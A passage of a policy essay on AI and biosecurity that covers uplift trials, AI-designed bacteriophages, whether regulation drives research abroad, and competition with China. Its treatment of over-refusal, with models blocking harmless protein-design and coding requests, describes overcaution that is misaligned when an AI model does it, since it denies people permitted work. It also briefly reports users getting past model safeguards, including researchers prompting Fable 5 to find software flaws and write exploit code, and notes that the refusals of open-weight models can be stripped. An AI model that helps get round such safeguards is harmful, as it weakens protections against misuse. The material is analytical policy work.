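*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that didn't require a laboratory. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on two sets of longer coding and design problems, each usually under only one of the two conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, possibly less than the novices had.

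The commentary *Novice Uplift?* gives the rates behind the published figure of 4.16 as 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. The ratio of those rates is about 3.4, so the published figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The table shows these figures beside those from the laboratory.

| What researchers measured | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
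| Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Completing a typical laboratory task (estimate) | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Answering computer-based questions correctly | 5% | 17% | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Part of the contrast comes from comparing ratios. AI raised success at growing cells by 13.5 percentage points and accuracy on the computer tasks by 12, but the second gain is far larger as a ratio because so few novices could answer the questions without help. The gain in growing cells also narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be partly due to chance.

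There is also a real difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Language models are best at answering hard questions, and in Zhang's study they often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. A participant in that study could do well by copying the model's answer, but a novice in the laboratory who got a wrong answer had to notice the error, order other materials and spend days on another attempt. Chan and colleagues report a similar gap. A leading model scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions on which expert virologists scored 22.1 percent, yet models of about that generation did not increase the number of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks.

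Neither study tested anything close to a full attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could put an answer into practice. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and an inventory that contained the right materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Both studies used models from 2025. Nearly 90 percent of the participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, but at least one developer, Anthropic, has since made its safeguards much stricter.

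The results of the Cambridge trial also surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks, against 12 percent of the internet group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Even a large uplift on laboratory tasks therefore need not mean an equally large increase in risk.

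### Trained users and the companies' own tests

A novice with a chatbot is the easiest case to study, but perhaps not the most dangerous. METR (2026) notes that the Cambridge trial directly tested only that case. METR evaluates AI models, and its researcher Luca Righetti helped lead the trial. Trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to create something new. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

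Chan and colleagues think uplift depends heavily on the user. A lone amateur gets information but still lacks skill and equipment. People with some university training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. A state programme already employs specialists, so it may gain little in relative terms, though even a small gain could be dangerous. Insiders may get around the checks that would stop an outsider.

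Most of the evidence on trained users comes from the companies that sell the models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which 33 biologists with doctoral-level training wrote plans for hypothetical biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully viable.

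Outsiders can do little to check those scores. Anthropic chose the tasks and decided what counted as a good plan. It has sound reasons to keep the details secret, but without those details nobody else can tell whether a team that scores 0.64 is close to success or still lacks something essential. The trial was also on paper, so it measured the part of the work where models are strongest. The company's incentives could bias its results in either direction, because understating the danger helps it sell the model, while overstating the danger makes the model look powerful and supports the rules the company wants. Other developers may disclose less. Meta reported that it had run a trial with novices for its Llama 4 model in 2025, but gave no results.

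Independent testing is growing. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Up to two-thirds of the money could therefore come from companies whose models the lab may need to criticize.

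There is some evidence that trained people are trying to misuse models. Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis, reports that Anthropic blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons, and that some suspicious requests appear to have come from state laboratories abroad. Here too, the public depends on the company's account. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, says in the same article that today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk. He is more concerned about future models built specifically for biology.

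### Viruses designed with AI

Those models can already design whole viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria. Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for these viruses, called bacteriophages, starting from a small, well-studied one. When they made and tested the designs, 16 worked. Hindustan Times reports that the new viruses infected and killed *E. coli*, and that this was the first time generative AI had helped write a complete, working genome.

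This is stronger evidence about design tools than any benchmark, because the viruses had to work in the real world. But making a working phage is still far from making a virus that could cause a human pandemic. Chan and colleagues cite later work showing that the designs were evolutionarily close to known phages, although they warn that limited novelty does not make a virus safe. A new genome can also be harmless, since a pathogen needs several other properties to cause a pandemic.

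The scientists in the experiment could also put each phage into a dish of bacteria and soon see whether it killed them. Nobody can test in a dish whether a virus would spread through a human population, and design tools improve largely by learning from such tests. Evo 2's developers also left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. When other researchers retrained the model on 110 harmful human viruses, it gained only a modest ability to predict one dangerous property. But that was one attempt, and it did show that leaving out data is an incomplete safeguard.

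Chan and colleagues say that no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed in a laboratory that it works. This is only partly reassuring, because responsible scientists would not attempt such a study and anyone else would be unlikely to publish one.

Design tools have also needed expert users so far. But AI agents can take the first steps in operating them for a user, according to *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), the RAND assessment in which models refused many of the tasks. The researchers call for targeted tests of whether the agents can also produce useful designs.

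### Do slow experiments protect as much as they delay?

Critics who expect AI to add little danger but do a lot for medicine must assume that slow physical work holds back attackers more than researchers. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine, so better health comes with the possibility of misuse.

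Developing a medicine and preparing an attack may require the same knowledge, but the work that follows differs. A medicine has to pass clinical trials and a regulator's review, which take 86 of the 117 months in Sertkaya and colleagues' averages. If AI halved the other 31 months, which go on laboratory and animal studies, the medicine would arrive about 13 percent sooner, while a project that consisted only of laboratory work would take half as long. An attacker doesn't need approval, and doesn't have to show that a product is safe or that every batch is the same. On timing alone, then, the bottleneck slows medicine more than it slows an attack.

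For most attackers, however, the problem is being unable to complete a step at all, since they can wait out a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has four independent steps, two intellectual and two physical. An amateur with a 20 percent chance at each step has a 0.16 percent chance of completing all four. A trained group has the same 20 percent chance at the intellectual steps but 80 percent at the physical ones, which gives it a 2.6 percent chance overall. If AI raised everyone's chance at the intellectual steps to 80 percent, the amateur's overall chance would rise to 2.6 percent and the trained group's to 41 percent.

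AI has multiplied both chances by 16, but it has added about two percentage points for the amateur and 38 for the trained group. Physical difficulty therefore protects the public much better from amateurs than from people who have already overcome it. Real projects are more complicated than this calculation. If the steps in the Cambridge trial had been independent, a 1.42-fold gain on each of the three core tasks would have multiplied the rate of completing the whole sequence by about 2.9, but Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of only 1.32. People who are good at one task tend to be good at the next, and wrong advice on a single task can still stop them.

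Other differences favour the legitimate researcher. A cancer biologist can buy materials openly, ask colleagues for help, send work to an automated laboratory and repeat a failed experiment many times. She also benefits from partial help, such as a model that only saves her an afternoon of coding, whereas an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten still has no weapon. Hundreds of thousands of researchers can use the same help, while very few people want to start a pandemic.

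A critic can therefore consistently hold that AI already helps cancer researchers a good deal and amateur attackers only a little, and the evidence from 2025 fits that position fairly well. To argue that AI also gives little help to a well-equipped group of attackers, the critic would have to name an obstacle that such a group faces and a cancer researcher does not. The best candidate is the need for secrecy, which limits whom the group can recruit, what it can buy and how freely its members can learn from one another. A terrorist cell can't escape that problem, but a state that runs a weapons programme in its own laboratories has much less need to hide.

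## Whether strict rules move laboratories and companies abroad

Critics of AI-specific rules warn that work would move to less regulated countries. The warning usually combines the claims that scientists emigrate, that companies put new work elsewhere, and that a field grows faster abroad because it has slowed at home. Any of these can be true without the others. A company can open a foreign laboratory and hire local people, and a field can shift to another country without anyone moving if scientists there publish more.

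To show that a strict rule drove scientists abroad, a study would have to track individuals and find that those in the restricted field left more often than those in a similar unrestricted one. Evidence about companies has to include when and why they made their decisions, because a firm may build abroad to be near customers or expertise. A country's share of the world's papers in a field can fall because other countries are catching up in every field, so the fall should be compared with the trend in a neighbouring field that the rule did not cover.

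### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on newer lines with private or state money.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy reduced American research. They counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also emerged in the United States in 1998 but that the policy did not cover. If American scientists fell behind in stem cell research but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

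American stem-cell research output was 35 to 40 percent lower than expected. The gap was 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 but shrank to 29 percent over the next four years, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, while the others recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Some of the early decline may reflect uncertainty rather than the funding limit, since scientists spent much of 2001 waiting to learn what the new president would allow.

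*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall loss. The study counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells and compared each country's share of them with its share of papers in two unrestricted fields.

| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
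| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 10 countries with constraints on the research | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| 34 countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues counted papers up to 2010, and only 42 of those appeared in the field's first five years, so even a severe early slump would hardly change their total. They also cite a finding that American scientists lost ground in deriving new cell lines, which was the work the policy targeted. However, fewer than a tenth of the field's papers were about deriving cell lines.

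The ten constrained countries did much worse than the United States. Most of them made the research illegal, whereas the US government only withheld its own funding. The comparison is imperfect, because countries whose voters object to embryo research might have done less of it anyway. Still, it suggests that a legal ban would push out far more work than a limit on funding.

Some of the American work moved, but often to another state. States that started funding the research in 2005 or 2006 pulled well ahead of those that never did. Other American scientists stayed in the country and collaborated with researchers abroad. Almost 30 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, and American scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with only 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields.

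Neither study tracked individuals, so neither shows how many scientists emigrated. Fred Gage, a prominent researcher at the Salk Institute in California, stayed in the country but told the magazine The Scientist that he was "limiting my effort in this field" (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*). A count of emigrants would not include researchers like him.

Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which researchers said American reluctance gave them a chance to make a difference. But other countries were already strong. Only five of the 16 founding papers had an American corresponding author, and four had an Israeli one. Furman and colleagues also found no statistically significant rise in worldwide stem-cell output relative to output on RNA interference.

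### Gene splicing in the 1970s

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that assigned each type of experiment a level of physical and biological containment (Talbot 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). A member of a committee set up by EMBO, an organization of European molecular biologists, recalled that the committee came to think the American approach was "just madness". American scientists therefore had some reason to consider working abroad.

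Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the federal government. At the city council's request, Harvard and MIT suspended their riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied the question. In early 1977 the council let the work resume under a local safety law. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call the law the most restrictive in the country, although Time's *Doomsday* described its standards as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council later extended the law to private companies and made them share the cost of enforcing it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

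Companies came to Cambridge despite the rules. Biogen, a Swiss firm, opened a laboratory there in 1982, and *From Controversy to Cure* reports that Alfred Vellucci, who had tried to stop the research as mayor, attended the ribbon-cutting. Cambridge is now the centre of the world's densest biotechnology cluster, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023).

The historian Robin Scheffler argues in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that the rules helped. Lenders and property developers needed to know that a laboratory would be allowed to operate before they paid for one, and a settled local law gave them that assurance. A simpler explanation is that Biogen would have put up with the law to be near Harvard and MIT, where one of its founders worked. The federal government also dismantled its strictest controls in 1979. The Cambridge case is good evidence that moderate rules need not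 drive companies away from a place with unusual advantages, but weaker evidence that rules attract them.

### German companies in the 1980s

German companies put some biotechnology work abroad, which Bain called an "exodus" in *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence*. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) studied how German drug makers responded to a strong protest movement against genetic engineering. In 1988 the board of Hoechst, a chemical and drug company, decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany. In the same year BASF chose the Boston area for its main biotechnology research centre, and Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California.

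Silvia (1999), in *Reversal of Fortune*, blamed the Gene Technology Act of 1990 and claimed that thousands of entrepreneurs had left, without giving a source for the number. But the three companies made their decisions two years before the Act. They may have expected a strict law, though their immediate problem was not knowing what the authorities would allow. Hoechst got approval for an insulin plant near Frankfurt in 1985, and local residents challenged it. In November 1989 a court stopped the plant because no law expressly permitted genetic engineering. The plant didn't open until 1994.

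The delay depended heavily on where in Germany a company was. Weber and colleagues found that approval could take a few months in Bavaria and four years or more in Frankfurt. One executive told them that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30 percent. Schering, based in Berlin, avoided the delay without leaving the country by hiring a company in the more conservative south-west to make its new drug.

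Arthur Daemmrich, writing in Silvia's collection, doubts that there was an exodus. Figures show that German investment in the American chemical industry, which includes drugs, grew mainly after 1992, when Germany was already relaxing its rules. That is a fair objection to the larger claims, but the figures are too coarse to rule out a smaller movement, since investment ran at about $2 billion a year in the 1980s and BASF's new laboratory cost $84 million to build. Leff reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the laboratory would open with 230 staff, about 50 of them scientists.

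The companies also had other reasons to go abroad. In 1981, years before the dispute over its insulin plant, Hoechst agreed to pay Massachusetts General Hospital $70 million over ten years, partly so that its scientists could learn the new methods there. According to Bain, BASF was looking for new markets as well as a friendlier climate.

Moving abroad caused problems the companies hadn't foreseen. Weber and colleagues found that it separated biotechnology staff from coworkers who knew how to develop and sell a drug. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011) reports that this separation slowed the launch of new products. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, two smaller firms that kept their work in Germany and Austria, did better, though they also specialized in medicines and so had more reason to persist.

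Some of the loss was temporary. After Germany eased the law in 1993, scientists who had gone to American companies began to return, according to Start Up's *Reversing the Flow of the German Brain Drain*. By 1998 the number of German biotechnology firms was nearly doubling each year. Deregulation was not the only cause, because funding also became much easier to get. Munich had gone from two venture-capital firms to sixteen in four years, and public banks would lend a start-up twice what private investors put in. Large laboratories abroad were harder to bring back. Bayer's chief executive called it "illusory" to expect the company's biotechnology research to return.

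### What AI changes about moving

Biology laboratories are hard to move. They need staff who know how to work together, and moving takes time. BASF started building in Massachusetts two years after deciding to go there. Public grants also usually tie academics to the country that funds them. Daemmrich cites a 1992 survey in which 44 percent of multinational companies did no research abroad, but that survey is more than thirty years old and companies' habits may have changed.

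An AI model has few of these ties to one country. Its developers can copy the code in minutes and rent computing power abroad. Most biological design tools need only a small team and modest computing power. The developers don't have to emigrate either, because many of the groups in Epoch AI's database already have a foreign partner who could run the training, much as American stem-cell scientists relied on colleagues abroad.

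The laboratory work and clinical trials that follow the design of a molecule are much harder to move abroad. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must satisfy the American regulator wherever it designed the molecule.

A strict American rule on training biological models might therefore move the training abroad while most laboratories, trials and jobs stay. That weakens the warning that the biotechnology industry would leave, but it also means developers could avoid the rule cheaply. Training and laboratory work may become harder to separate, however. If laboratories begin retraining their models continuously on new results, as the experts NTI interviewed expect, a rule on training could start to move laboratories too.

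### A rule on developing a model or on selling access to it

While Hoechst's insulin plant stood idle, the American company Eli Lilly sold Germans insulin it had made in the United States with the same kind of technology. The German restrictions applied to making the product, so they burdened the domestic producer but not its foreign competitor. A safety standard for the insulin itself would have applied to both.

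The German protesters still got much of what they wanted. They feared pollution and escaped microbes from a factory near their homes, and an insulin plant in Indiana could not release either into the river Main. But moving the developers of a dangerous AI model abroad does little to protect the country they left, because people can use the model from anywhere.

AI laws can apply at either point. A rule on development might require a company to test a model before it finishes training, or forbid certain training data. If the company complies, users everywhere get a safer model, even in countries with no AI law. But the rule binds only developers within the government's jurisdiction, and they can move abroad to avoid it.

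A rule on selling access applies to anyone who wants customers in the market it covers. The EU AI Act largely works this way, since its duties cover companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. An American developer that moved to Singapore would escape these duties only if it also gave up its European customers. The American DNA-screening policy applies to foreign suppliers in the same way.

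A sales rule protects only against people who buy in that market, unless the company finds it easier to follow one standard worldwide. It also has little influence on a university group abroad that gives its model away, because the group has no customers to lose. Many biological design tools come from such groups. *Governing the AI-biotech Convergence*, which RAND posted in January 2026, warns that uniform global standards are difficult to enforce because technology can cross borders. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, call for international cooperation for the same reason.

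### How leakage weakens a rule

Leakage, the share of a rule's intended risk reduction that is lost when work moves abroad, can weaken a rule without making it worthless. If a rule would cut the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack from 1 percent to 0.6 percent without leakage, 25 percent leakage would leave the chance at 0.7 percent. That reduction could easily justify an inexpensive rule.

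The number of developers who leave is a poor measure of leakage. Thirty groups that predict the shapes of harmless proteins could move abroad with almost no leakage, though the country would lose some good science. Leakage could be nearly complete if a single company moved and then published the weights of the world's most dangerous model. It could even exceed 100 percent if the company would have kept the model secure at home and its new host didn't require it to.

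Leakage also depends on the period over which it is measured. A rule might keep a dangerous ability off the market for one year, until a foreign developer releases an equally capable model. Assuming the same risk each year, leakage over five years would be 80 percent, because the rule would prevent only the first year's risk. Governments could use that year to improve DNA screening or stockpile vaccines.

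Relocation weakens one part of the critics' argument. If a team moves to another country and finishes its cancer model there, patients still benefit, so a critic can't count the same research as both lost and relocated. The home country loses the jobs, the tax revenue and the ability to supervise the team. American stem-cell research did lose output, but the loss was largest in the first three years, before scientists had found other funding and partners.

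No study has measured leakage from an AI-specific rule. The stem-cell and German figures count papers, laboratories and investment, and come from fields where moving was slow and expensive. Leakage from a rule on model development could be much larger, especially if users can switch to capable models from China or elsewhere without moving.

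## Whether China would gain

China could gain from a strict American rule on AI models in four ways. Its biology models could catch up with American ones or overtake them, more people could use Chinese models, its drug industry could grow stronger relative to America's, and its armed forces could benefit. Any of these could happen without the others. An American biologist who downloads a Chinese model to avoid an American safeguard increases the use of Chinese models but does not help a Chinese drug company. China's drug industry could also overtake America's for reasons unrelated to AI rules.

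### How close Chinese models are

Estimates of the American lead over China in general-purpose models range from almost nothing to about a year. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index suggests Chinese models have largely erased the lead, and that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, estimated it at six to nine months in June 2026. Others doubt that benchmark gains mean China has solved its shortage of computing power. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models from all countries were less than a year behind the leading closed models.

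Those estimates are about AI in general. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that Chinese frontier models perform comparably to leading Western ones on benchmarks of dual-use ability in biology. The Cambridge trial showed that such benchmarks are a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory, but they are a better guide to how useful a model is to a scientist who wants a paper explained or an experiment checked. A Chinese model may already be an adequate substitute for those tasks.

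The United States was well ahead in biological design tools in 2024, by Bloomfield and colleagues' count. But many developers publish their tools, so a Chinese group can use an American tool without building its own.

A rule's effect on the American lead would depend on whether it delayed releases or slowed development. Suppose the lead is eight months and a law adds one month of testing before each release. The lead in released models would fall to seven months and stay there, because a company can train its next model while officials test the current one. If a law instead made American development 10 percent slower, China would gain about 1.2 months every year and catch up in under seven years. Most of the proposals described so far, including Anthropic's, would require tests and reports, so they are closer to the first case unless the government blocks a release.

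Some rules could slow Chinese developers too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Identity checks on users would make distillation harder, and limits on publishing the weights of dangerous models would leave foreign developers with fewer models to build on.

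Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules for a lead that disappears within months makes no sense, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a reasonable objection to promises of a lasting lead. But a country can renew a short lead with each new model, so it may still be worth having. Fast diffusion also increases leakage, which weakens the case for restricting American models.

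### Whether blocked researchers switch

Many people have switched to Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in the summer of 2026 Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the amount of text processed each week. Its interviewees attributed the switch to price. For routine work, which is most corporate work, a cheaper model can cost up to 50 times less. The figures do not separate biologists from other users, or people avoiding a safeguard from people saving money, so we can learn very little from them about what a biosecurity rule would do.

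There is only anecdotal evidence on whether blocked biologists switch to Chinese models. The biologist whom Cremieux published expects Chinese models to make up for any regulation within a year, but does not report having switched to one. Customers who threatened to cancel their Claude subscriptions over Fable 5's safeguards may have stayed or moved to another American company.

When Fable 5 blocked a request, Claude Opus still answered it, so switching to a Chinese model was worthwhile only if that model was better than Opus. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused more harmless tasks than any other model in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design study, so a protein designer who left Claude for it might have been worse off.

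A model that refuses often can still be unsafe, because its filter can block a lot of harmless work while letting a persistent user through. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese frontier models ship with significantly less effective safeguards against misuse than Western ones. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so a user with enough skill and hardware can remove the refusals altogether. A legitimate researcher could do that too, though few wet-lab biologists would know how.

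Some developers outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, tracks biological and other risks in models from 15 developers, including American and Chinese ones, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Its *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving.

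A broad law could cause much more switching than company policies have. If every American developer had to block the same requests, the only alternatives would be foreign models and weights that people had already downloaded. A narrow law would give most biologists no reason to switch.

Even if many users switched to Chinese models, China might not benefit much. A university sends money and data to China if it pays a Chinese company to host the model, but not if it downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. In either case, the developer gains a reputation and users who build tools for its model, which may help it later.

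### The export order on Fable 5

A US government order cut off two American models in June 2026, though not because of biology. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

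Anthropic says the order was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, prompting the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. A US official confirmed the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, but the government's letter explained little. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but named no such use and applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. The essay also casts doubt on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code.

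Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld nothing that a foreign attacker couldn't get from a Chinese developer. But the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it tested only one reported technique, not everything Fable 5 could do.

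The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Users had been without the model for almost three weeks. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The episode is weak evidence about whether restrictions push customers to Chinese models, because Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout and customers were already switching because of price. It is more useful as evidence about how to write a rule. The order was based on nationality but left no time to build identity checks, so it cut off the country's own researchers along with everyone else.

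### What has driven China's drug industry

The evidence that China will overtake the United States in biotechnology is much stronger than the evidence that AI rules would be the cause. Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in 2022 to study the field's security implications. According to the news agency IANS, an analysis the commission published in June 2026 found China moving faster in strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. The table combines those findings with reporting by the trade publication BioSpace.

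| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A priority for two decades, and in the 2026 five-year plan | No national biotechnology strategy |
| Trial approval | Two-track system that yields early human data faster | Slow Phase 1 starts; FDA reforms began in summer 2026 |
| Manufacturing | Partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants, announced in 2025 | Three federally backed facilities announced, none operating |
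| Investment | Extensive use of state-backed funds | Cancelled research grants and budget cuts |
| Data | Treated as a national resource, including for training AI | The commission recommended the same in 2025 |

The commission is not neutral, since its job is to recommend ways to strengthen the American industry. Its executive director, Caitlin Frazer, told BioSpace that China's approach is to "steal, scale and strangle" competitors. But people outside the commission describe similar causes. Brad Stewart, who leads the life-science practice at the advisory firm BDO, pointed to China's cheaper labour, land and power, its access to capital and talent, and a slow American regulatory system.

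BioSpace says China passed the United States in the number of clinical trials about six years ago, while the commission says China led the world in trials launched each year by 2024. By either account, China was ahead before the European and Californian duties on AI developers took effect. One important Chinese reform dates from 2018 and lets a company begin a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days.

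The number of trials measures activity, not how many good drugs it produces. Opinion surveys are even weaker evidence. In one by Cure, a healthcare innovation coalition, 85 percent of senior American industry and academic leaders said the United States would lose its lead within ten years. The result shows how worried they are, but some of them would benefit from the lighter regulation and larger budgets that such worry encourages.

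A rule on AI models would not affect most of these drivers, such as how quickly a hospital in Shanghai can enrol patients, what a factory costs to build or how many grants American agencies cancel. In the example worked through earlier, the complete loss of an AI design tool delayed a ten-year drug programme by eleven months. A company that lost its tool to a badly written rule would notice that delay, but being able to start human trials sooner in China is an advantage with or without AI.

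American companies now run some of their first human trials in China. Part of China's growth in trials therefore comes from drugs designed in the United States, and a rule that slowed American drug design would leave Chinese hospitals with fewer of those drugs to test.

A strict licensing rule would matter more, because a Chinese rival that didn't have to wait for permission could reach patients first and take much of the market. In future, Chinese design tools could also overtake American ones if China pooled medical and genomic data to train them while American law kept similar data from developers. But a restriction confined to data on what makes viruses more dangerous would leave almost all the data that drug designers need.

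### American limits on Chinese biotechnology deals

Washington has already acted directly against China's biotechnology industry through two main measures, according to Mondaq. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from listed Chinese biotechnology companies, or from contracting with firms that use them for federal work. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 prohibits transfers of bulk human genetic data to China, with a threshold as low as 100 Americans.

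On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed going further. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) explains that the rule would bar Americans from buying stakes in, or forming joint ventures with, Chinese companies that do specified biotechnology work. The list includes conventional drugs, vaccines, certain bioinformatics tools and software for automated experiments. As written, the rule would stop American investment firms from backing most Chinese biotechnology companies. Ordinary licensing would remain legal, so an American company could still buy the rights to a Chinese molecule.

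The Treasury says its proposal is meant to protect national security, and its concerns include the proliferation of biological weapons, harm to supply chains, and military and surveillance uses. Many people see the proposal as a move in the competition with China. Its breadth supports that view, since it would cover ordinary pills, which have no obvious military use. The department has asked whether it should narrow the rule to advanced technologies, and set a December 7, 2026 deadline for comments. China's commerce ministry has also proposed restrictions.

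The measures may not succeed, because Chinese companies can turn to state funds. American investors would also lose their share of any profits. But the measures do target the industry that worries Congress. For a legislator mainly concerned about a Chinese lead in medicines, faster trials and restored research grants are likely to matter far more than whether an AI company has to test its chatbot before release.

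### Military benefit

The evidence on military biotechnology is mostly American suspicion. In December 2021 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes. The department's stated reason, quoted by Mondaq, was that they supported military users with biotechnology, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". In June 2026 the chairman of a House committee on China asked American drug companies about trials at hospitals affiliated with China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The national commission has warned of "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers", which is speculation. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, includes biology among its concerns about Chinese AI, along with warfare and hacking.

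Even if all these suspicions were correct, it is unclear how an American biosecurity rule would help the Chinese military. A state programme can use its own models, laboratories and specialists, and can download any model an American developer publishes. Some AI-specific rules would hurt the Chinese military, because keeping the most dangerous weights private or requiring identity checks would make American technology harder for a foreign army to obtain.

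A rule could still help China's military by slowing American AI as a whole. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His argument is a reason to avoid rules that hold back the training of general-purpose models, but it has little bearing on a rule about who may use a virus-design tool.

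### What China's own rules require

American rules disadvantage American developers only to the extent that Chinese developers face lighter ones. China regulates public AI services quite heavily, but mainly to control their political content.

| Chinese measure | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law (in force 2021) | Risky biotechnology research; listed agents and equipment | Binding |
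| Generative AI measures (2023) | AI services offered to the public, mainly their content | Binding |
| Ethics-review measures (2023) | Research projects, with extra review for high-risk ones | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (updated 2025) | Risks from AI, including help with biological weapons | Guidance |
| Gene-synthesis consortium standards | DNA orders and customers of member companies | Voluntary |

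China's Biosecurity Law sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for medium- and high-risk work. Buyers of listed equipment and biological agents must register their purchases so that the authorities can trace them, and individuals may not own these items. Like the American select-agent rules, the law regulates physical materials and laboratories. According to ChinaTalk, a few sections could plausibly cover the screening of DNA orders, but China has no national screening requirement.

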